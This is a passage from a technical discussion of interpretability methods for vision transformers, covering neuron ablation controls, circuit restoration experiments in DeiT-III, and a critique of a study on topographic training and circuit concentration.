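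Accuracy can also hide sharing, because classes compete. Removing the collie neurons removes those shared with border collies, but it also removes the border collie's closest competing class, so border collie accuracy may even rise. Recording how far the border collie score itself falls would reveal the loss. In Transformers, however, normalisation can mask differences between scores, so *Granular Concept Circuits* uses accuracy for its Transformers. It reports a drop of 33.85 points after ablating the neurons it had linked into circuits, compared with 0.81 for the same number of random nodes. Recording both accuracy and scores is best.

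The neurons should be chosen using one half of the images and the losses measured on the other half. The losses can then be averaged over all target classes and compared with the average after shuffling the class names, as in the overlap test. This shows whether sharing is higher than chance.

### Better controls for whole circuits

The strongest interventions so far in ViTs concern circuits, sets of units that are enough to reproduce a model's decision about one class. Zhang extracted circuits for 100 ImageNet classes in DeiT-III, a supervised ViT-B/16. About half of the network's 74,160 units are feed-forward neurons, and the average circuit contained 15% of all units. Zhang tested each circuit on images of its own class and of others, so a circuit that always predicted its own class would have failed. The circuits agreed with the full model on about 90% of the images, compared with at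 most 68% for random sets of the same size.

To test whether these circuits matter, Zhang removed 70% of the model's weights in one step and then restored some of the weights inside a class's circuit. For the pruning method with the clearest result, this undid 93% of the damage, measured by the drop in each class's log-probability. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits, from random sets of units, or from outside the circuit but with similar importance scores undid at most 42%. For American alligators, pruning reduced accuracy from 92% to 48%, and restoring weights in the alligator circuit brought it back to 92%.

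Restoration complements ablation because general disruption can't explain a recovery. Wang and colleagues' pruning experiment lacked the other-class control. The circuits include attention units as well as neurons, though, so the result doesn't show that neurons alone would behave this way.

Zhang also found that circuits of classes from the same semantic group overlap more than circuits of classes from different groups, as the clustering claim predicts. But 2.66% of the units appeared in at least 90% of all the circuits, about 14 times as many as random circuits of the same size would share. The network depends on these hubs for nearly every class, which is a good reason to subtract the losses of unrelated classes. Restoring the circuit of a related class and comparing the result with restoring that of an unrelated class would extend the sharing score to this experiment.

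### More concentrated circuits without purer neurons

Interventions on groups of units can disagree with scores for single neurons. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* trained small ViTs on 100 ImageNet classes, with the units arranged on a grid and a penalty on differences between the weights of neighbouring units. The penalty strength α was 0, 0.1 or 1.

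For each of 20 classes, the study took the 16 units that the class activated most. It copied their activations from an image of that class into the network while it processed an image of another class, and measured how much the class's score changed. The baseline was the same operation on 16 random units. Without the penalty (α = 0), the chosen units had 1.68 times the effect of random ones. The ratio rose to 2.27 with α = 0.1 and to 2.79 with α = 1. Between α = 0 and α = 1, the average monosemanticity of single neurons stayed flat, at 0.234 and 0.236, and accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.6%.

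The evidence for the concentration is weaker than the reported p-value below 0.0001 suggests. The test treats 60 combinations of class and training run as independent, but there were only three runs for each α. Comparing the three run averages gives p = 0.082. The measure also ignores direction, so it counts a patch that lowers the class's score as much as one that raises it. The study chose the units by activation alone. With the strongest penalty, their average distance on the grid was 9.95, compared with 10.62 for random units, so they hardly formed a spatial cluster.

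The penalty acted on the output weights of the attention layers, not on the feed-forward modules, so the study doesn't show how knowledge neurons would respond. But Zhang found a similar disconnect when comparing a pruned ViT with one that had only been fine-tuned. Across 100 classes, changes in the size of a class's circuit had no clear relation to changes in how well the class's most important last-block neurons separated it from other classes. A group of neurons may therefore be important for a class even if no single neuron in it looks coherent, and a test that scores only single neurons would miss that group.
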